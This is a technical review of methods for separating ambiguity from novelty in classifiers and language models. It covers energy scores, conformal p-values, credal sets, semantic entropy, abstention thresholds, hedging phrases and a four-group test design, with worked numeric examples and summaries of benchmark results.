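If the average logit is constant, F depends only on the softmax probabilities. In a two-option system whose logits average zero, the logits always have the form (a, −a), so (10, 10) cannot occur. The ambiguous stroke gets (0, 0), which gives the lowest possible F, about 0.7. A rule that treats low F as a sign of novelty would flag the stroke as the least familiar input. A builder can check for this problem by calculating the average logit for each of a varied set of inputs. If the average hardly changes, F is just another summary of the softmax probabilities.

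Shah's results fit this account. Scoring inputs by an ordinary five-class network's energy instead of its largest softmax probability raised the average success rate over three tests from 55.7% to 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The energy score may do better in other networks, but its formula gives no reason to expect that.

Further training can give the constant a meaning. In energy fine-tuning, the program adds this penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

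max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

E is the energy, x_in is a familiar training example, and x_out is an unfamiliar one. The penalty pushes the energy of familiar inputs below the margin m_in and that of unfamiliar inputs above m_out. It applies to every familiar example, whether clear or ambiguous, so the network can give the stroke a high F without making either digit more probable. People often attribute this behavior to the plain energy score, but it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

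### Confidence far from the data

The overconfidence of ReLU networks, which Shah traces to a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues, can distort all the scores based on logits. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. A large enough multiple of an input lies in a region that extends forever, where each logit changes at a constant rate as the multiple increases.

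Suppose the two logits there are 0.3t and 0.1t, where t is the scale of the input. At t = 1 their difference is 0.2, and softmax gives the first option 0.55. At t = 100 the difference is 20, and softmax gives it more than 0.999999. F rises from 0.9 to 30, so the more extreme input counts as more familiar under the energy score. Separate sigmoids give about (1.00, 1.00) at t = 100, which looks like a perfect match for both options.

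Distance scores do better if the features keep changing as the input grows, because the distance to every center then grows too. They can still fail if the features stop changing. For sensors whose readings have no upper limit, the simplest protection is to check separately that each reading lies within the range seen in training.

### A p-value for each option

The thresholds so far have been arbitrary, because a fit score of 0.2 has no fixed meaning. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, replaces each score with its rank among the scores of known examples. The builder sets aside n labeled examples that were not used in training. For each one, the system calculates a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the example fits its correct class. One possible score is the distance from the example to the center of that class.

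For a new input x, the system calculates the score s(x, y) for every option y, as if y were correct. The p-value of the option is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration digits. If 61 of them fit their own labels no better than the stroke fits "1", the p-value of "1" is 62/100, or 0.62. If 54 fit no better than the stroke fits "7", the p-value of "7" is 0.55. The shoe fits both digits worse than every calibration digit fits its label, so both of its p-values are 1/100, or 0.01. The p-values need not sum to one because the system compares each option separately with the calibration scores. With two options, their sum can range from 0.02 to 2.

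The system then returns the set of options whose p-values exceed a chosen error rate α. With α at 0.10, the stroke's p-values (0.62, 0.55) give the set {1, 7}, and the shoe's (0.01, 0.01) give an empty set. An empty set is possible only if the calibration set is large enough. With nine examples, no p-value can be below 0.10, so the set is empty at α = 0.10 only if every option fits worse than all nine examples, and it can never be empty at α = 0.05.

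An actual stroke may not get such high p-values, because it would have to fit both digits about as well as typical examples do, and many ambiguous strokes lie at the edge of both classes. Such a stroke might get (0.08, 0.07) and also produce an empty set. Its p-values would still be well above the shoe's, so a builder should keep the p-values as well as the set.

The p-values also depend on the underlying score. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) gives minus the softmax probability as a common choice. With this score, if softmax gives both the stroke and the shoe (0.5, 0.5), their p-values are identical. If the network usually gives the correct digit more than 0.95, both images will get two low p-values and an empty set, which means only that no digit stands out as clearly as usual.

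### What the coverage guarantee says

Conformal prediction is appealing because its error rate is guaranteed whatever the model. Javanmardi and colleagues state that if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. Exchangeable means that every order of the examples is equally probable, which holds if they are independent draws from the same source. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 99 calibration examples and α at 0.10, coverage is between 90% and 91%.

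The coverage probability is an average over random draws of the calibration set and the new input, so it does not apply to each input separately. If 90% of digit images are easy and 10% are hard, a system can reach 90% coverage by always including the correct digit for the easy images and never for the hard ones. Calibrating each option only against its own examples gives a separate guarantee for each digit, but not for the hard images of that digit.

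The guarantee does not cover the shoe, because the shoe does not come from the same source as the calibration digits. The right response would be an empty set, since no set of digits could contain the shoe's true label, but the theorem does not imply that the shoe will get one. A shoe whose features resemble those of a "7" will get {7}.

An empty set never contains the correct option, so the theorem implies that at most a share α of familiar inputs produce one, on average. A system that reports novelty whenever the set is empty therefore raises false alarms on at most that share of familiar inputs. The theorem sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on how many unfamiliar inputs the system catches.

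Javanmardi and colleagues use credal sets to get guarantees for individual inputs. Suppose the credal set for one input gives option A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the correct option for that input with probability at least 0.9, provided the true probabilities lie within those ranges. Without that assumption, the method needs calibration data with the full distribution of labels for each input, such as the judgments of many annotators. The method still doesn't help with the shoe, because the shoe has no true distribution over the digits.

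### Conformal p-values as possibilities

Conformal p-values also connect possibility measures to frequencies, which these measures otherwise lack. If each option's p-value serves as its possibility, the possibility of a set of options is the largest p-value in it. The coverage guarantee then means that the correct option has a possibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of familiar cases. A tester can check this by counting, which is impossible with most fit scores.

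The largest p-value is usually below one, so these possibility distributions are subnormal. Dividing each distribution by its height, which is its largest value, makes it fit the standard theory. Division never lowers a value, so the sets of options with possibility above α stay the same or grow, and they still contain the correct option at least as often as the guarantee requires. But division also turns the stroke's (0.62, 0.55) into (1, 0.89) and the shoe's (0.01, 0.01) into (1, 1), so the shoe's empty set becomes {1, 7}. The normalised version is just as valid for familiar inputs but useless for detecting novelty, so the system should store the largest p-value before dividing.

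### Costs, failures and recent results

The methods differ more in the data they need than in computing time.

| Method | Data needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to each class | Labeled examples of each option | One distance per option, or a search through stored examples | Shoe and "7" have similar features; wrong widths |
| Separate sigmoids | Ordinary labels, or labels that allow several answers | Hardly any, but needs training | Outputs sum to one when there are two options |
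| Energy of an existing network | None beyond the data for a threshold | Hardly any | Score repeats what the softmax vector shows |
| Energy fine-tuning | Examples of unfamiliar inputs | More training | New inputs differ from those examples |
| Conformal p-values | Held-out labeled examples | Ranking the scores | Same blind spots as the underlying score |

Shah compared several of these methods on photographs of apple leaves, which a network had to sort into four disease classes and a healthy class. The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers the most similar to leaves. Three of the methods also trained on 1,600 other unfamiliar images from ImageNet-O. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an unfamiliar image scored as less familiar than a leaf.

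| Method | Trained on unfamiliar images | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy of the same network | No | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate sigmoids | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra "other" class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

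Separate sigmoids were the best choice without unfamiliar examples, and they classified the leaves slightly better than softmax did. But they were still far from reliable. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 66% to 90% of the other group, compared with 21% to 31% for energy fine-tuning.

Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best method and excludes the extra class from the comparison, treating it as an upper bound because it had labeled unfamiliar examples. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images as the extra class. On this evidence, a builder who has such images should try the extra class first. These results come from one data set, though, and the extra class may not do as well elsewhere, since cars, textures and flowers are easy to tell from diseased leaves once a network has seen a broad mix of other objects.

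Outlier exposure trains the network to give unfamiliar images a flat probability vector. In the digit system, it would push the shoe towards (0.5, 0.5), the same vector the stroke already gets. This improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs by making them look ambiguous. Although that is reasonable when the system treats all doubt alike, it is self-defeating when the system has to tell ambiguity from novelty, and the method's scores do not show this drawback.

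*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benchmark of uncertainty methods, most of which do not score options separately. The tests used ImageNet, with textures and wildlife photographs as the clearly unfamiliar images. Ensembles and the credal method of Löhr and colleagues clearly beat a single network at detecting the unfamiliar images, while evidential methods were among the worst. The single network was highly competitive at a second task, rejecting familiar images that the model would misclassify. Hofman and colleagues conclude that for this second task, how a method builds its ensemble matters more than how it represents uncertainty. A builder who can run several networks may therefore gain more from them than from a different output layer, though the benchmark does not test the two together.

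None of these comparisons tests whether two high scores indicate ambiguity. The original apple-leaf collection included leaves with more than one label, for which two high scores would have been correct. Shah removed these leaves to keep the problem simple.

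## Language models, where the options are not fixed in advance

The leaf and digit classifiers choose from lists that their builders wrote, but a language model has no fixed list of answers. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must therefore sum to one, and so must the probabilities of all the complete texts that the model might write.

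Many of these texts mean the same thing. Probability is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so even a model that reliably names the right capital may give neither wording a high probability. The set of answers is also open, so it includes wrong answers that no tester would think to list, as well as replies such as "I don't know" and "Which film do you mean?". A language model can therefore respond to novelty and ambiguity in ways the digit classifier could not, but its training determines how often it does.

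### Three questions with the same spread of answers

Suppose someone asks a model each of these questions ten times, with random sampling. The counts are made up, and so is the composer.

| Question | Answers | Reason for the spread | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played Spider-Man in the film? | Tobey Maguire 4, Andrew Garfield 3, Tom Holland 3 | There are several films | Ask which film |
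| Name one component of the fire triangle. | Heat 4, fuel 3, oxygen 3 | All three are correct | Give any of them |
| Where was the composer Edrik Vansholt born? | Vienna 4, Prague 3, Oslo 3 | The model is guessing | Admit ignorance or search |

The Spider-Man and fire-triangle questions are both ambiguous because several answers fit, but only the Spider-Man question needs clarification. The composer example is a case of novelty.

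Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is a widely used measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) outlines the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, finds that each follows from the other.
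3. Give each group a share, either by adding the probabilities of its answers and rescaling or by counting the answers.
4. Take the entropy of the shares, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), over all groups c.

If six samples read "Paris" and four read "The capital is Paris", the entropy is 0.67 when every wording counts separately and 0 after grouping by meaning. Grouping does not distinguish the three example questions, because each has shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and therefore the same semantic entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. Softmax had the same problem with the stroke and the shoe.

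Real models may give different values. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes how a model that lacks the answer tends to spread its probability more evenly. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples give the same wrong answer, so the semantic entropy is zero. A model that always answered "Vienna" for the invented composer would therefore have the same semantic entropy as on a question it consistently answers correctly.

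The grouping rule can also separate answers that agree. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in separate groups. If each appears five times, the entropy is 0.69 even though the answers agree.

Checking whether answers contradict each other would help with some questions. Heat and fuel can both be components of the fire triangle, but a composer cannot have been born in both Vienna and Prague, so the check would tell those two questions apart. It does not separate ambiguity from novelty in general, because answers to an ambiguous question can also look contradictory. For example, two release dates for the first Harry Potter film look contradictory unless the answers say which country each date is for.

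### What one distribution over answers can show

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works well on ordinary trivia tests and poorly when several answers are correct. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the true distribution over answers, p\*, and the model's distribution, p:

Σ p\*(c) ln(p\*(c) / p(c)), summed over the answers c.

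If only one answer is correct, the distance reduces to −ln p(correct). With p at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distance is at least −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, whichever answer is correct. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error when there is only one correct answer.

The guarantee disappears when several answers may be correct. If the model predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the true distribution is the same, the distance is 0. If only the last answer is correct, the distance is 1.20. Tomov and colleagues prove that for every p over K answers, one possible true distribution is at distance 0 and another is at a distance of at least ln K. The first is p itself. The second makes the model's least probable answer, which has probability at most 1/K, the only correct one. A calculation on p alone therefore cannot establish which case applies, although some values of p may still occur with ignorance more often than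 others.

They extend the argument to ensembles. Suppose three models each put all their probability on a different component of the fire triangle. Their disagreement is as high as it can be, but their average gives each component a third, which may be exactly right. This objection is weaker than the one to single distributions, because each of the three models is badly wrong by the same distance measure, and their disagreement correctly indicates that error.

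To test the methods, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several answers each, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, and estimated the true distributions from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa gets 0.67 and Anna 0.33. They found that existing methods were close to random at predicting how far a model is from these text frequencies, which is harder than predicting whether its answer is wrong. For example, a model that answers "Elsa" 95% of the time and "Anna" the rest is always correct, but its distance is about 0.4, the same as if it had given the only correct answer to a question a probability of 0.67.

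### Tests on ambiguous questions

In *Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues ran the test closest to the three-question example. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another asks for any one of several correct answers, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. Human annotators checked the questions. The researchers then applied 16 uncertainty methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1.

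They scored each method by discarding the answers it rated most uncertain, up to 75% of the total, and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 means the method did no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it ranked the answers perfectly. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table shows averages over the five models.

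| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how close an answer is in meaning to the other samples. All 16 methods got worse whenever questions had more than one correct answer, but for opposite reasons. If N answers are equally good, each has a probability of about 1/N, so a correct answer looks more uncertain as N grows. With ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers. A real model may therefore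 answer "Tobey Maguire" ten times out of ten.

An earlier comparison in *MAQA* (2024) fits this pattern. Uncertainty scores got worse when questions had several correct answers, but much less so when questions were ambiguous.

The 2026 test leaves the main question open because it rewards high uncertainty both for ambiguous questions and for questions the model answers incorrectly. A method could therefore score 1 without distinguishing the two. The test also includes no reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

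Larger comparisons often leave out ambiguity. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two measures of agreement between samples, Deg and EigV, did best overall. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic and programming, but none of the test sets was designed to be ambiguous. When Goloburda and colleagues added ambiguous questions, the score for their version of Deg fell from 0.555 to 0.372, and the score for their version of EigV fell from 0.580 to 0.427.

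Correcting an uncertainty measure for ambiguity may help it predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports one setting in which a latent ambiguity signal raised semantic entropy's score from 0.676 to 0.766. With "oracle" ambiguity information, the score was only 0.678. If the latent signal helped only by identifying ambiguous questions, the oracle should have helped at least as much, so the signal probably carries other information about errors.

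### Whether the model recognizes the subject

A separate familiarity signal could show that the model doesn't know the composer, even if it always answers "Vienna". *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes such a signal inside language models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features indicated whether the model recognized an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

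The researchers then changed these features artificially. This could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features therefore influence refusal. The experiments concern only novelty. A model may also recognize a name without knowing the requested fact, or recognize a name that several people share.

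*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a question. It treats ambiguity in its test questions as negligible, so it too addresses only lack of knowledge. The DAPPr test on Mistral-7B has the same limit, since it measured only whether questions came from an unfamiliar collection.

Comparing several models can reveal an error that one model repeats. *Uncovering Confident Failures* measures how much more answers vary across similarly sized models than within each one. If one model always answers "Vienna" and another always answers "Oslo", each is consistent but they disagree, so the measure is high. The measure fails if the models share a misconception. It can also be high for an ambiguous question, if one model always assumes the 2002 film and another the 2017 one.

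In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a repeated-prompt test for detecting ignorance in a single model. The test adds an earlier answer to the prompt and repeats the question. If the model has not learned the answer, adding "Prague" may make it much more likely to answer "Prague", but if it has learned the fire triangle, adding "fuel" should change little. The proof by Tomov and colleagues does not rule out this method, because the test uses the change between two distributions. Tomov and colleagues list it among the methods that did well on unambiguous questions. Ambiguous questions could still produce misleading results, since adding "Tom Holland" to the prompt suggests which film the user means.

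### Scoring each answer separately

Another approach is to ask the model whether each candidate answer would be acceptable. Heat, fuel and oxygen could each get a fit score of 0.95, while each of the composer's three cities could get 0.05. The Spider-Man actors might also score highly, so the system would need a further check to decide whether to ask for clarification.

The weakness is that the model judges its own answers and may accept a wrong guess. The stated-confidence results above show that removing the sum-to-one rule is not enough. In that method, the model rates only the answer it gave, so other correct answers need not lower the rating. Yet the method's score fell the most when several answers were correct. The effect varied by model, and stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

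In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for a lower and an upper probability for each answer. Their approximate measure of ignorance is one minus the sum of the lower probabilities. With two answers, the measure is 0 if each has a lower probability of 0.5, and 0.8 if each has a lower probability of 0.1.

Their prompt still restricts the numbers, because the lower probabilities cannot add up to more than one. For example, England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, but a model that is certain both answers are correct cannot give each a lower probability of 1. Yang and colleagues also tried possibility scores, which can be 1 for both answers. They recommend these scores for open-ended questions because "none of the above" can have a high possibility without lowering the others. Leaving out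 that option would hide a poor fit, as it did for the shoe.

In a test published in March 2026, they gave models examples of a hidden rule for changing words, such as turning APPLE into BQQMF, and randomly put some output letters in lower case. Any mix of upper and lower case counted as correct. As the random variation increased, ordinary uncertainty scores rose, while the measures of ignorance stayed roughly flat. They also report that their measure of ignorance fell along with prediction errors as the prompt included more examples. These are useful tests of both ambiguity and lack of information, but random capitalization is a much simpler ambiguity than a question with two meanings, and having too few examples of a rule is different from not knowing a composer.

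### Credal language models

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, August 2026) proposes a method that keeps several distributions over answers instead of averaging them. The method adds small sets of trained weights, called LoRA adapters, to a fixed language model. Each adapter comes from a different training setup and gives its own probabilities. The lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become its lower and upper bounds.

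The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other answer. Otherwise it rules out any answer whose upper bound is below another answer's lower bound and returns the rest. For open-ended questions, it also tracks the probability of answers it never wrote out and adds this to the upper bounds, so unexplored answers can only make the system more cautious.

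The rule responds to disagreement between adapters, not to ambiguity itself. If every adapter gives the Spider-Man actors (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), each actor's lower and upper bounds are equal, and the system answers "Tobey Maguire" because 0.4 is above 0.3. If the adapters give each of the composer's three cities anything from 0.05 to 0.80, the system returns all three cities. Slightly different adapters could also make it return all three actors, so the returned set alone is not enough to tell ambiguity from ignorance. Storing the bounds as well would help, because wide intervals suggest ignorance and narrow ones suggest ambiguity.

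Manchingal and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. Corrupting the supporting text rightly lowered the share of single answers, but only from 87–92% to 65–71%. On open-ended questions, the method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy when both answered the same share of questions. The tests covered errors and unreliable context, but not how the method handles ambiguous questions.

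### What hedging words convey

Users usually see words such as "probably" instead of a set of probabilities. Liu and Cohan studied these words in 13 models on 11 data sets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further responses and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged the confidence for each hedging phrase.

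For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same data set and by 0.26 on other data sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrases' confidence levels also differed little from each other. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, they typically varied by only 8% of the mean within a data set. The order of the phrases seemed fairly stable across data sets for most models, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 after the researchers removed sentences without a hedge.

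Models and people also read the phrases differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings of 115 phrases to interpret hedges from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models often used "possible" to convey much less uncertainty than people attach to it. GPT-4o's hedges still predicted errors better than semantic entropy on science questions, but worse than guessing on grade-school mathematics. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026) reports a related bias, in which language models ranked probability phrases much as people do but assigned them higher probabilities.

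Numerical statements can be more informative, depending on when the model makes them. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (August 2026) asked web-research agents for a confidence score at every step. The agents used two Qwen3.5 models, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The final score ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 85% of comparisons, but the score halfway through the task did so in at most 60%. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early scores applied to work they later discarded.

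All these results treat confidence as a single quantity. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey from July 2025, found no earlier discussion of how verbal statements might distinguish uncertainty in the data from a model's lack of knowledge. A user who reads "Probably Vienna" cannot tell whether the question was unclear or the model was guessing.

### Refusing to answer and giving a reason

A system can also refuse to answer when its uncertainty is above a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) shows how to choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors in a held-out set of examples and adds a margin for chance.

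Suppose there are ten candidate thresholds, and one of them accepts 500 answers, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the simpler of the paper's two formulas gives an upper bound of 11.3% at 95% probability, so the threshold fails a 10% limit. With 2,000 answers and 80 errors, the bound falls to 7.6% and the threshold passes. As with conformal prediction, new questions must come from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantee also requires fixing the list of thresholds in advance and correcting for their number. The printed algorithm instead tries every observed score without the correction, so a builder should follow the theorem.

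This method controls how often the system is wrong when it answers, but it doesn't show why the system refuses a question. With a threshold on semantic entropy, the system would either answer all three example questions or refuse all three.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether models can identify the source of their own uncertainty. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model must answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question is unclear or incomplete, or write "Model Uncertain" if the question is clear but too hard for it. The table shows F1 scores for some of the 18 models tested. An F1 score combines how many cases a model finds with how often its label is right.

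| Model | Knowledge: "Data Uncertain" | Knowledge: "Model Uncertain" | Reasoning: "Data Uncertain" | Reasoning: "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

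As a baseline, a model that wrote "Data Uncertain" for everything would score 66.7 for that label and 0 for the other, and one that chose between the labels by coin toss would score 50 for each. On knowledge questions, most of the "Data Uncertain" scores in the table are therefore only slightly better than using that label every time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly do better than either baseline, since each scores fairly high on both labels. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, solved slightly more of the reasoning problems than the ordinary version but never correctly identified its own limits on them.

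Even the better scores may overstate how well models separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge, because the unclear and the hard questions came from different collections. In the reasoning part, for instance, many of the incomplete problems were originally grade-school exercises, while the hard ones came from mathematical olympiads, so a model could often choose the right label from the style of the question. The "Data Uncertain" group also includes questions that are unanswerable for reasons other than ambiguity. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) divides its 650 test cases more finely, separating ambiguity, a missing document and insufficient ability.

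Ren and colleagues found that models were about as accurate when they had to name the source of their uncertainty as when they could write "I don't know". They also trained two small Qwen3 models, rewarding them for using the correct label on rewritten mathematics problems. The models' labels improved on knowledge questions as well, with no loss of accuracy.

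## Testing whether a system separates the two

A system can pass a test of whether it tells ambiguity from ignorance just by recognizing which collection an input came from. A sound test therefore has to vary familiarity and ambiguity independently, which gives four groups of inputs. One of the system's two signals should change only with ambiguity, and the other only with familiarity.

### Four groups of inputs

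The table gives one example from each group for the digit system, with made-up fit scores. The novelty signal is one minus the height, and the ambiguity signal is the smaller score divided by the larger.

| Group | Example | Fit scores for "1" and "7" | Novelty | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | Clean "1" | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | Stroke with a faint bar | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
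| Unfamiliar, clear | "7" in a foreign style | (0.03, 0.30) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar, ambiguous | Similar stroke, scratched in sand | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A tester can check whether a real system behaves like this in six steps:

1. Choose the two signals and fix all settings before running the test.
2. Assign inputs to groups without using the system's output. Several people judge whether each input is ambiguous, and the contents of the training data determine whether it is familiar.
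3. Make sure the training data contain ambiguous inputs like those in the test. Otherwise the "familiar, ambiguous" group is partly unfamiliar.
4. Record both signals for every input.
5. Compare the groups in pairs, mainly pairs that differ in only one factor.
6. Repeat the test with other kinds of unfamiliar input and with newly trained copies of the system.

The shoe belongs to none of the four groups, because an image with no digit is neither a clear digit nor an ambiguous one. Its scores of (0.05, 0.05) give an ambiguity of 1.00, and scores of (0.05, 0.01) would give 0.20, but neither number means anything. Inputs whose true answer is not on the list need a separate group, where the tester checks only the novelty signal.

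### AUROC and AUPR

Testers usually measure how well a score separates two groups with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve for a novelty score, they lower the alarm threshold and plot the share of unfamiliar inputs above it against the share of familiar inputs above it. The area equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. The percentages that Löhr and colleagues and Shah report for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones are AUROCs.

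In the four-group test, some AUROCs should be high and others close to 50%. The table gives the ideal values, where each AUROC is the chance that an input from the second group scores higher than one from the first.

| First group and second group | Novelty signal | Ambiguity signal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar clear, unfamiliar clear | 100% | 50% |
| Familiar ambiguous, unfamiliar ambiguous | 100% | 50% |
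| Familiar clear, familiar ambiguous | 50% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar clear, unfamiliar ambiguous | 50% | 100% |
| Familiar ambiguous, unfamiliar clear | 100% | 0% |

Real systems will miss these values, partly because many ambiguous strokes lie at the edge of both classes and so are a little less familiar than clean digits. Results also vary by chance. With 100 inputs in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 4 percentage points. The last row matters most for a system that asks a question about ambiguous inputs and calls a person about unfamiliar ones, because it compares those two kinds of input.

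Most published tests include only the comparison in the top row, or a similar one. Suppose a detector gives every input a low, medium or high novelty score, and a tester tries it on 100 inputs of each kind.

| Score | Familiar clear | Familiar ambiguous | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 0 | 80 | 60 |

The detector's AUROC is 91% for telling unfamiliar inputs from clear familiar ones, which many researchers would consider good. It drops to 39%, worse than guessing, when the familiar inputs are ambiguous. Like softmax entropy, the detector responds to any kind of uncertainty.

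An ordinary benchmark would barely show the problem. The AUROC for a mix of familiar inputs is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so the detector still scores 88% when 5% of the familiar inputs are ambiguous. The effect could be far larger in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, 5% of the rest are ambiguous, and the system raises an alarm at every high score. It then raises 60 alarms for unfamiliar inputs and 396 for ambiguous familiar ones.

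Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 13% in this example, but would be 100% without the ambiguous inputs. Recall, the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger an alarm, is 60% with or without them. The AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the familiar inputs are all clear and medium scores also trigger the alarm, precision is 82% when half the inputs are unfamiliar and 4% when one in a hundred is. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of inputs. It also depends on which group counts as the target.

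### Dirty-MNIST and disentanglement benchmarks

The Dirty-MNIST study by Mukhoti and colleagues in 2021 was an early test with three of the four groups. The training set included clear and ambiguous digits, so both were familiar, and images of clothing served as the unfamiliar group. The study's method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), keeps the softmax output and adds a separate novelty score, the density of the input's internal features.

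The design has no inputs that are both unfamiliar and ambiguous, so it cannot show whether an ambiguity signal still works on unfamiliar handwriting. Clothing also looks nothing like digits, so the novelty is easy to detect.

Researchers call producing separate estimates that each respond to one source of uncertainty "disentanglement". In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared methods with this goal in mind. Hofman and colleagues call it the most prominent study of its kind and say that it covers tasks such as OOD detection and selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that the study did not include credal sets.

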